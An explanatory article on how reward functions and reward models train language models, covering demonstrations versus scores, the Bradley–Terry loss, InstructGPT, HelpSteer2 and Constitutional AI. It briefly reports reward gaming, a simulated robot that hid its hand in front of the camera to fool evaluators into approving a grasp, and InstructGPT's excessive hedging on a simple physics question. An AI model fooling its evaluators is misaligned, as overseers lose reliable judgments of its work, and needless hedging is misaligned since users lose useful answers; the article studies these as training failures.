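# Reward functions and reward models: training a language model by judging its answers

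## What is the difference between showing a model an answer and judging the answer it gives?

A reward function is a rule, program or model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number rating the answer. A reward model is a reward function that is a neural network, usually trained on human or AI judgments about which of two answers is better. Companies that build chat assistants use both to train language models. The language model writes an answer, so nobody has to supply one for it to copy. The reward function scores the answer, and a training procedure then changes the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

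The simpler way to train a language model is to show it good answers, written by a person or another model, and make it more likely to reproduce them. Most current assistants are first trained this way, then trained on scores given to their own answers. A written answer and a score carry different information, which affects what a model can learn and how the training can go wrong.

### From continuing text to answering questions

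In *Large Language Models*, Türkoğlu (2026) defines a large language model as a neural network that learns from large text collections to generate text by predicting what comes next. The model handles text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The prompt is the text a person gives the model, and the completion is the whole answer the model writes in reply. To produce a completion, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Training changes the model's parameters, the numerical weights it uses to compute the probabilities.

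In pretraining, the first stage, a model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an optimization procedure adjusts its weights to reduce the error. This produces a base model, which continues text and only sometimes answers a question. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may follow it with "What is the capital of Germany?", because quiz questions in its training text usually come in lists. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the same behavior in Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B,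 a model that had further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step in turning a base model into an assistant. Developers collect prompts with good completions and train the model to raise the probability of each token in those completions. The task is still next-token prediction, on different text. OpenAI began training InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with SFT on answers written by hired labelers. This took little computation compared with pretraining. For OpenAI's largest models of that generation, Türkoğlu reports 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT, 60 for the reward-based training that followed, and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, the base model. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second. These figures don't include the cost of having people write and compare answers.

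*Select and Improve* (2026), a study of how SFT and reward-based training work together, writes this in symbols. A language model π assigns to each prompt x a probability distribution over completions y. SFT takes a list of pairs (x, y) and maximizes the sum of log π(y | x), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each supplied completion. The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. SFT therefore raises the probability of each supplied token, given the prompt and the supplied tokens before it, and the model writes nothing of its own in the process.

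The letter π stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner tries actions and receives rewards for them. A policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation. For a language model, as *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) explains, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and a finished completion is a sequence of actions. When a score arrives only at the end, it is often simpler to treat the whole completion as a single action. "Policy" then means the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over completions for each prompt. People call the same network a predictor when they judge how well it matches existing text, and a policy when they judge the results of its choices.

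### Instructive and evaluative feedback

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook on the subject, distinguishes two kinds of feedback at the start of its second chapter. Instructive feedback gives the correct action, regardless of what the learner did. Evaluative feedback "depends entirely on the action taken" and indicates how good that action was, but not whether a better or worse one existed. Sutton and Barto regard the use of evaluative feedback as the most important feature distinguishing reinforcement learning from other types of learning. They say it also creates the need for exploration, because a learner that receives feedback only on the actions it has tried must try different ones to find the best. They describe both kinds of feedback in their pure forms and note that a learner can use them together.

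The idea is older than computers. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed in his Law of Effect (1911) that an animal is more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction followed it, and less likely if discomfort did.

Barto (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning in Motor Control*, points out that teaching a physical skill involves both kinds of feedback. A trainer can show the learner the movement or guide the learner's arm through it, which provides a standard to match. A trainer can also say that the last attempt was better than the one before. Some evaluation needs no trainer, as when a basketball player sees whether the ball went through the hoop. Barto describes a 1993 experiment in which Lipitkas and colleagues trained a network to move a simulated arm to a target by outputting six numbers that shaped the forces on the joints. Nobody knew which six numbers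 would bring the hand to a given target, so nobody could supply examples. But the researchers could easily measure where the hand ended up, and they scored each movement by its distance from the target and its speed on passing it. After a few thousand scored movements, the network reached new targets with reasonable accuracy. Barto explains that it needed so much practice because it in effect had to search the possible settings of all six numbers for each pair of starting and target positions. He adds that reinforcement learning usually needs more experience than supervised methods that use a model of how the controls affect the movement, because it extracts less information from each attempt.

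Researchers have often confused learning from correct examples with learning from evaluations. Sutton and Barto recount that Frank Rosenblatt, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, pioneers of neural networks around 1960, described their systems in terms of reward and punishment, although the systems learned from correct examples. Some later textbooks described such networks as learning by "trial and error". Sutton and Barto say this confusion was part of the reason research into genuine trial-and-error learning became rare in the 1960s and 1970s. The two kinds of learning are easy to confuse because a network that learns from examples also produces an output, receives feedback on it and adjusts. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, locates the difference in the feedback. The error in supervised learning comes from comparing the output with a target, so it includes the direction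 in which the output should have moved. An evaluation, whatever its size, doesn't include that direction.

By this test SFT is instructive, because the supplied completion stays the same whatever the model would have written. The model's current probabilities affect only the size of the correction. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likens SFT to behaviour cloning, an older technique in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions without using a reward. Both methods depend heavily on the quality of the demonstrations and do worse in situations the expert never encountered, where the learner has no example to follow and one error can lead to the next.

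### The capital of Australia

Suppose a model receives the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and can write only three completions. It writes the right answer, "Canberra", with probability 0.3, "Sydney" with probability 0.6, and "I don't know" with probability 0.1.

A demonstration consists of the prompt together with the correct completion, "Canberra", and it doesn't depend on what the model has already learned. Training on it makes "Canberra" more likely, and because the three probabilities must add up to one, the other two completions together become less likely by the same amount. But the demonstration doesn't indicate which of those two is better, even though many people would prefer "I don't know" to a confident "Sydney".

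When a model is trained with scores, it has to answer first, and the reward function then rates that answer. Six times in ten the model writes "Sydney" and gets a low score. The score shows that "Sydney" was a poor answer, but not that "Canberra" is the right one, or even that a better answer exists. When the model happens to write "Canberra", it gets a high score, and training can then make that answer more likely. The designer of the reward function can also choose what score "I don't know" gets. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) suggests a very high score for a correct answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer, and warns that the balance is hard to get right.

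A reward function scores only the answers a model produces, so it cannot teach the model an answer that never comes up. If the model gave "Canberra" a probability so close to zero that it never produced the word, a long series of low scores for "Sydney" would not reveal the capital, but one demonstration would. Goldberg raises this difficulty about "I don't know", which a model may never write unprompted, and proposes some supervised training first so that the phrase turns up often enough to score. This is one practical reason why models are usually trained on demonstrations before they are trained on scores.

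The difference between a demonstration and a score is greater in real completions, which run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. A demonstration specifies every token, but a score is usually one number for the whole completion. A reply with nine sound sentences and one false one may therefore get a middling score that doesn't show which sentence was false. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

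A labeler's false beliefs do harm under both methods. A labeler who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will write "Sydney" when demonstrating an answer and give "Sydney" full marks when judging one.

### Rewards, losses, metrics and utilities

In *Select and Improve*, a reward function R takes a prompt x and a completion y and returns 1 if y is correct and 0 if it is not. Other reward functions return any number on a scale. The data for this kind of training contains only prompts. The model π generates the completions, and training aims to maximize the average of R(x, y) over them. The SFT objective, by contrast, averages over completions that somebody else wrote. R may be a test suite for computer code, a comparison with a known result, or a person reading the answer. It may also be a reward model, which has learned to score answers from examples of people's choices.

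A reward is easily confused with other numbers used in training, such as the training loss. An optimizer computes the loss from the model's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce it. In SFT, the loss is the negative of the log-probability above, so it falls as the model assigns more probability to the supplied completions. A reward comes from outside the model. For example, a test suite that returns 1 for a working program doesn't use the weights of the model that wrote it, so a separate rule has to convert the result into a change of weights. When the reward function is itself a neural network, training involves both a loss and a reward. The reward model has its own loss, which measures how badly it predicts people's choices. Once it has been trained, its output is the reward that the other model is trained to increase.

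An evaluation metric is a number people use to judge a model, normally on prompts kept out of training. The same formula can serve as reward and as metric, but the two scores can diverge. Verma describes a training run in which the training score held at 0.50 while exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that matched the reference answer, fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. Lambert calls the reward in training on human preferences a proxy at best for what developers want, and Verma adds that a program that checks answers mechanically can still check the wrong thing.

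In decision theory, a utility function describes an agent's preferences by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. A reward function, by contrast, is part of the developers' training setup. They can switch it off when training ends, and the finished model will still answer. We would have to study the model to learn whether training has left it with any preference about rewards, because the definition of a reward doesn't tell us.

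### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Anyone who can judge the answer about Australia can also write it, so judging has no obvious advantage there. It is more useful for tasks where people can recognize a good result but can't easily produce it or define it with rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed this problem with simulated robots and video games at OpenAI and DeepMind. It gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward function would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows what formula captures a well-scrambled egg. With a rough approximation, the robot often satisfies the formula without doing what its owner wanted. Demonstrations help only if a human can give them, which is hard when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a person's. The paper sought a method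 for tasks where people can "only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it".

Having a person score everything would have been impractical, because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore ran three processes at once. The policy acted in the simulation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to increase its predicted reward. A person compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and either picked the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the person's choices and supplied the rewards for the policy. DeepMind (2017) called this network a "reward predictor" and stressed that it replaced the rewards an agent would otherwise collect from its environment. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found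 it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

A person made 900 comparisons in less than an hour to teach a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. Meanwhile, the policy built up about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The person's comparisons trained a reward model, which did the rest of the judging.

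The backflip experiment does not show that comparisons were the only way to get a robot to flip. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to build a reward function by hand for such behaviour, but OpenAI's post includes one, a few lines of code that took two hours to write. It produces a backflip, though OpenAI considered it much less elegant than the one trained from comparisons. Using comparisons was also faster, and the researchers preferred the result. Christiano and colleagues made the comparisons for this task themselves, so the experiment does not show that untrained people could have done the same. They also did not run a rival system trained on demonstrations.

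Other experiments in the paper used eight standard robotics tasks that already had a reward function. The researchers hid it from the learner and used it only to check the outcome. Most of the feedback came from contractors, who were given a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, the results nearly matched those of ordinary training on the true reward. On one task, a four-legged walker, people's choices worked clearly better than artificial choices computed from the true reward, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the method made substantial progress on most of the seven games, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

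The timing of the judgments also mattered. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model was trained only on early, clumsy play and captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley repeated endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to continue while the policy learns.

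Continued feedback does not help if the judge cannot see what happened. In another of OpenAI's experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera. To the evaluators, this looked like a grasp, and they approved it. The researchers then drew thick white lines in the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth.

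## How does a reward model learn to score an answer from rankings?

The reward model in the backflip experiment learned from people's choices between short video clips. For language models, developers replace the clips with written answers and usually build the reward model from a language model too. Raters still only say which answers they prefer. The reward model must learn from those choices to give a numerical score to any answer, including ones nobody has judged.

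### From a ranking to preference pairs

Developers start with a set of prompts and a policy that has usually been through SFT. For each prompt, the policy writes several completions, which differ because it chooses tokens partly at random. A rater, either a person or another AI model, ranks the completions from best to worst.

The developers then split each ranking into preference pairs. A preference pair is two completions of the same prompt, with the one the rater ranked higher labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Suppose the policy answers the question about Australia in three ways, and a rater ranks "Canberra" first, "I don't know" second and "Sydney" last. This ranking gives three pairs: "Canberra" over "I don't know", "I don't know" over "Sydney", and "Canberra" over "Sydney". A ranking of K completions gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four completions give six pairs and nine give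 36.

Labeling a completion "chosen" means only that it was better than the alternative, not that it was correct, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book. If the policy had written only "Sydney" and "Melbourne", the rater would have had to rank one wrong answer above the other. Lambert also reports that developers commonly assume the completions should come from the model in training or a closely related one. Different models write differently, and the reward model will later have to score text from the model in training.

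### Why raters compare answers

Developers could instead ask people to grade each answer from 1 to 5. Grades can also show how much better one answer is than another, but people use grading scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) examined experts' aesthetic judgments and found that the average grade ranged from 2.30 for the strictest rater to 3.65 for the most generous. Some raters gave a 1 or a 5 only 10 percent of the time, while others did so 81 percent of the time. A 3 may therefore be a high grade from one person and a low grade from another. Asking people to compare two answers avoids much of this problem, because a strict rater is strict about both.

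In the same study, raters who compared pairs produced rankings closer to the group's consensus than raters who gave grades. The correlation between one rater's ranking and the consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for grades. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) tested eight people on image captions and found that they worked faster and agreed more when they compared. Both studies are about images, so they are only indirect evidence about written answers.

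*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) found no such advantage in translation, where raters agreed with each other about as much when grading as when comparing. In the study, 16 people graded 800 machine translations on a five-point scale, and 14 people compared the same translations in pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.231 for grades and 0.239 for comparisons. Adjusting the grades for each rater's own average and spread raised their alpha to 0.282. No similar correction exists for comparisons. Raters were more consistent with their own earlier judgments when they compared, but with so few people the difference could have been chance.

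Kreutzer and colleagues also trained a reward model on each kind of data. Scores from the model trained on adjusted grades more closely matched a standard measure of translation error. So much of the trouble with grades can be corrected if each rater has graded enough answers to reveal their habits.

Grading and comparing may also draw attention to different things. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected grades for answers shown one at a time, then for answers shown in pairs. The two sets of grades were inconsistent about which answer was better in 58 percent of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to people attending to different qualities when they have two answers in front of them. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that on complex tasks, even choosing between two answers takes a good understanding of the subject and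 careful thought.

### A language model that outputs one number

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. The last layer in the stack produces a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. An output layer normally converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this output layer with a much smaller one, called a linear head. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to produce the score.

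The reward model reads the prompt and the completion together. In the usual design, which Lambert describes in *Reward Modeling*, the head takes as input the hidden state at the last token, often a special end-of-text marker. Because these networks read from left to right, the hidden state at any token can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole answer.

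In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI started from a language model that already wrote summaries and added a head with random weights. Such a model's scores are meaningless at first. But the network beneath the head has already learned a great deal about language, so it only has to learn from the comparisons which features of a text go with people's choices.

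### The Bradley–Terry model

The training data contains choices but no scores, so developers need an assumption that connects the two. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to analyse paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength p and assumes that the chance of item 1 beating item 2 is its share of their combined strength:

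P(1 beats 2) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

An item with three times the strength of its rival therefore wins three times in four. A neural network can output negative numbers, which would make no sense as strengths, so researchers write each strength as e^r, where r is the score. This is positive for any r. The formula becomes

P(1 beats 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Dividing the top and the bottom by e^r₁ gives

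P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It turns 0 into 0.5, large positive numbers into values near 1, and large negative numbers into values near 0. The final formula uses only the difference between the two scores. This difference is the logarithm of the odds, so a gap of 1.5 means odds of e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1.

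Training looks for the network weights that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product, and as in SFT the loss is the negative of its logarithm. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

and the optimizer reduces its average over all the pairs. When the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If the chosen answer scores 3 points higher, the loss is 0.049. If it scores 3 points lower, the loss is 3.049. The loss pushes the two scores apart with a force equal to one minus the predicted probability of the choice that the rater made. A pair that the model already predicts with 95 percent confidence hardly affects it, but a pair that it gets confidently wrong affects it strongly.

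### Scoring the three answers about Australia

Suppose after some training the reward model scores "Canberra" at 2.0, "I don't know" at 0.5 and "Sydney" at −1.0. The rater's ranking gives three pairs to check these scores against.

| Chosen | Rejected | Difference in score | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | "I don't know" | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 |
| "I don't know" | "Sydney" | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 |
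| "Canberra" | "Sydney" | 3.0 | 0.953 | 0.049 |

The mean loss is about 0.15, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives all three answers the same score.

If we add 10 to every score, the answers get 12.0, 10.5 and 9.0. The differences are still 1.5, 1.5 and 3.0, so the probabilities and the loss don't change. The comparisons therefore can't determine whether "Canberra" should get 2.0 or 12.0. A score has no absolute meaning, so a positive score doesn't mean that an answer is good.

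Scores for different prompts are not directly comparable. Both completions in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every answer about Australia and subtracting 10 from the score of every poem about frogs would not change the loss. If "Canberra" gets 2.0 and a poem gets 3.0, the poem isn't necessarily better. Using one network to compute all the scores may keep similar prompts on roughly similar scales, but nothing in the training data requires it. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their finished model's scores so that summaries written by people averaged zero, but this moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

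Unlike shifting the scores, doubling them changes the predictions. Doubling them to 4.0, 1.0 and −2.0 lowers the mean loss from 0.15 to 0.03. With only this ranking, the optimizer could keep reducing the loss by spreading the scores further apart. Disagreement between raters limits the spread. If eight raters in ten prefer "Canberra" to "I don't know", the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39 between the two scores.

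The size of the gap between two scores therefore reflects how reliably people choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. If two letters differ only in a spelling mistake and nearly every rater notices it, the correct letter gets a much higher score, although the improvement is trivial. A serious error in a medical answer may produce only a small gap if half the raters miss it.

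### InstructGPT

The best-known early use of this procedure for a general assistant is InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired about 40 contractors to judge completions for some 33,000 training prompts, four-fifths of them from OpenAI's customers. For each prompt, a labeler graded each of four to nine completions on a scale of 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about faults such as harmful advice, and then ranked the whole set. The reward model learned from the rankings. The researchers encouraged labelers to mark ties where two completions seemed equally good, and dropped the tied pairs from training.

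Ranking up to nine completions at a time produced many pairs quickly, but each completion in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model was trained on the same completions repeatedly. It overfitted in a single pass through the data, learning details of the training examples that didn't help it predict new choices.

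Ouyang and colleagues solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together. The model scores each of the nine completions once, and the average loss over all 36 pairs contributes to a single update of the weights. This also saves computation, because the model would otherwise process each completion once for every pair it belongs to. The researchers still trained for only one pass over the data, since further passes quickly made the model worse at predicting choices it had not seen.

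They used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could predict choices slightly better, but its training was less stable and it needed far more compute to run.

The labelers agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons. Labelers in a separate group, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed with one another on 77.3 percent. To test whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of particular people, the researchers divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by labelers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6 percent of those made by the group left out. The second figure is close to the rate at which labelers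 agreed with one another. The test covers only labelers whom OpenAI had selected, partly for their agreement with its researchers, and who followed its instructions.

Labelers preferred the answers of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. The separate group of labelers had similar preferences. But these results don't measure the effect of the reward model alone, because InstructGPT had also learned from written demonstrations. In the same evaluations, training on the demonstrations alone (SFT) improved on GPT-3, and training on the reward model's scores improved on SFT.

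### Margins, full rankings and grades

The standard loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Raters often record the difference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert reports that developers usually reduce this to which answer is better before training. For Llama 2, Meta tried to use the extra information by subtracting a margin m inside the loss, which became −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m). In Lambert's example, the chosen answer has grade 5 and the rejected answer has grade 2, so m is 3. If the reward model's scores also differ by 3, the loss is 0.693 instead of 0.049, and the optimizer continues to push the scores apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit had diminished as the models grew.

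Other developers use the whole ranking at once. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best answer from the full set, then the best of the remainder, and so on. With the scores above, the chance of picking "Canberra" from all three is 0.786, and the chance of then picking "I don't know" over "Sydney" is 0.818. The probability of the ranking is their product, 0.64. For two answers, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry. For longer rankings, Plackett–Luce has the advantage of treating each ranking as one observation, whereas the pairwise loss treats the three pairs here as three unrelated choices. According to Lambert, Starling 7B, an early open model, used a reward model of this kind.

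A regression reward model learns from grades that raters give to individual answers, rather than from comparisons between pairs. It is trained to predict the grade, usually by minimizing the squared error between its output and the rater's grade, so its scores can be read on the same scale the raters used.

For years it was hard to say whether grades or comparisons made better reward models, because public datasets contained one or the other, for different prompts and answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) collected both for the same prompts and answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Raters saw two answers to a prompt, graded each on a five-point scale, and then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could reject both answers as worthless, but they couldn't call them equal, because the researchers wanted to stop raters from avoiding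 a choice.

The team then trained reward models from the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The result is the percentage of prompts for which the better answer gets the higher score, averaged over four categories. The one new method multiplies the loss for each pair by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, which works like showing the model the clearest cases several times.

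| Training method | Starting from Llama | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness grades | 93.0 | – |
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry scaled by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best versions of the two approaches scored about the same, 93.0 for regression and 92.7 for Bradley–Terry. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as the training uses all the information in it. Training on grades and then comparisons gave 93.7, and a further adjustment of the weights raised this to 94.1. The scores differ by only a point or two on one dataset and one test, so they are better evidence that the methods perform similarly than that one of them is best.

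The combination probably helped because comparisons pick up differences that grades miss. When two answers had the same helpfulness grade, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. Overall, though, the grades and preferences matched closely, with a correlation of 0.90. They agreed much better than in *Peering Through Preferences*, perhaps because the NVIDIA raters saw both answers when they graded them and the researchers averaged over several raters.

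The choice of method also affects what developers can do with the scores. The regression model's scores mostly fall between 0 and 4, where 4 means a perfectly helpful answer, so developers can discard every answer that scores below a certain level. The best Bradley–Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, and none of these scores has a fixed meaning. Developers can use them to pick the best of ten answers to one prompt, but not to tell whether any of those answers is good enough to keep.

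### Copying judgments instead of answers

Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model "via supervised learning to predict the human-preferred summary". This is the same kind of learning as SFT, with the rater's choice as the right response. In Sutton and Barto's terms, the reward model receives instructive feedback, and the policy then receives evaluative feedback from the reward model. Training a policy on such scores therefore still involves copying, because the reward model learns to copy people's judgments instead of their answers.

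Comparing two answers takes a person less work than writing one, and the reward model scores most of the answers, as in the backflip experiment. In InstructGPT's reward training, the policies generated about 256,000 completions for some 31,000 prompts, and the training could proceed without a person judging any of them.

A reward model is less accurate on answers unlike those in its training examples. If it has learned from comparisons of short, polite answers and the policy starts to write something quite different, it will still produce a score, but the score may be badly wrong.

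A reward model also learns from rater choices that the developers would regret. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the size and density of the cannonball. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. The labelers may then have favoured hedging, and the reward model may have learned to score it highly.

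Instructions can also change between one set of judgments and the next. While collecting the training data, the OpenAI researchers asked labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed this order in the final evaluations because they cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness, but the reward model had learned from judgments made under the earlier instructions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe InstructGPT as aligned with the preferences of a particular group of paid labelers following the researchers' instructions, and do not claim that it represents human values in general.

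### Raters who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model allows for disagreement because it predicts probabilities. But it gives each answer a single score, as if all raters shared one scale of quality and departed from it only by chance. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer "I don't know" to "Sydney" because they value honesty about ignorance, and 40 percent prefer "Sydney" because it at least attempts an answer. The best-fitting scores put "I don't know" about 0.41 above "Sydney". The gap would be the same if every rater were unsure and chose "I don't know" six times in ten. The scores therefore don't show whether raters disagree with each other or are each unsure, and in both cases a policy trained to maximize the score will favour the answer chosen more often.

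Labelers often disagree about which answer is better. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports that its student annotators agreed on 70 percent of comparisons for helpfulness and 86 percent for harmlessness. InstructGPT's labelers agreed about 73 percent of the time, a rate that could arise in different ways. They might always agree on 45 percent of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, in which case more than half of the comparisons would contain no information about quality. Or each labeler might have an 84 percent chance of picking the more popular answer on every pair. Researchers need several judgments of the same pair to distinguish these cases, but because of cost, most InstructGPT comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each.

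Wang and colleagues collected several judgments per pair, usually three to five, and used them to reduce disagreement in the data. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Agreement was 0.489 at first. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair and discarded the 10 percent of pairs on which even these three were far apart. It reached 0.878 after they also left out pairs with an average preference close to zero, which made up 22 percent of the samples.

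Filtering out outlying judgments makes sense if they are mistakes, because a reward model learns little from contradictory labels. But if people disagree because they want different things, filtering hides the disagreement, and the reward model scores controversial answers like any others without learning that they are controversial. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) instead estimates each worker's reliability together with the rewards. This should help against careless raters, but any such method has to distinguish them from raters in a minority with different preferences. Ouyang and colleagues argue that the average preference is sometimes the wrong target, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group whose members' judgments should perhaps count for more. They suggest training models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups, but add that no system can satisfy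 everyone at once.

### Preferences that go in a circle

The Bradley–Terry model also implies that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If raters prefer answer A to B by odds of 4.5 to 1, and B to C by the same odds, then they must prefer A to C by 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20 to 1. The scores in the Canberra example have this pattern because gaps between scores add up. Real raters may not follow it. They might split almost evenly between A and C because the two answers have different merits and are hard to compare.

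In the extreme case, preferences form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, since A's score would have to be higher than itself. *Lecture 8*, the slides accompanying Lambert's book, lists such intransitive preferences among the known weaknesses of preference data and associates them with complex choices. It adds that preferences change over time and with how a question is framed.

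Cycles can appear even if every rater is perfectly consistent. Imagine that three people rank a brief, a thorough and a friendly answer:

- Anna ranks them brief, thorough, friendly.
- Ben ranks them thorough, friendly, brief.
- Carla ranks them friendly, brief, thorough.

Two of the three people prefer the brief answer to the thorough one, two prefer the thorough answer to the friendly one, and two prefer the friendly answer to the brief one. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all three answers get the same score, so the reward model predicts an even split on every pair, despite the two-to-one majorities. Its scores don't show that all three people had definite preferences.

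The usual way of collecting data makes cycles hard to detect. A labeler who has to put nine answers in a single order can't record a cycle, even if separate comparisons would have revealed one. And if only one person judges each prompt, nobody will notice a cycle in the majority's preferences.

A model that reads two answers together and picks one can represent cyclic preferences, because it doesn't have to score each answer separately. Wang and colleagues trained models of this type on their data, and the best reached 90.0 on RewardBench, below all of their scoring models. Such models also create a problem for the next stage of training, because reinforcement learning requires a reward for each completion, and no set of rewards can match every preference in a cycle.

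## Who or what can give the verdict?

Most of the raters so far have been people, who work slowly and have to be paid. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a team of fewer than 20 trained annotators who compared answers to provide training data for reward models. Each preference pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70, and the team finished about 2,000 to 3,000 a week. The cost is modest, but at that rate 200,000 pairs would take well over a year. If the developers change what they want from the model, they may have to collect the judgments again.

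Developers therefore look for cheaper judges. Another language model can compare the answers, with or without a list of criteria, and for some tasks a short program can check them. These judges also differ in how much of an answer they assess and in the mistakes they make.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used a language model as the rater in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains its objections, and they wanted to train it without having people label which answers were harmful. Instead, they wrote a short list of principles in plain English, which they called a constitution.

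The researchers started with a model trained on human feedback solely to be helpful, so it often went along with harmful requests. They gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to draw out bad behavior. People had written 42,496 of these, and a language model had generated the rest. In the paper's example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then asked the model to criticize its answer under one of the principles and rewrite the answer to address the criticism. The new version called the plan an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The model revised each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time.

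The researchers used SFT to train a fresh pretrained model on these revisions and on ordinary helpful answers. The resulting model already wrote harmless answers fairly often, so the reward training that followed had good answers to reinforce.

AI judgments came in at the next stage:

1. The new model wrote two completions for each harmful prompt.
2. A separate language model, the feedback model, received the conversation, one principle and the two completions, labeled (A) and (B). One principle asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
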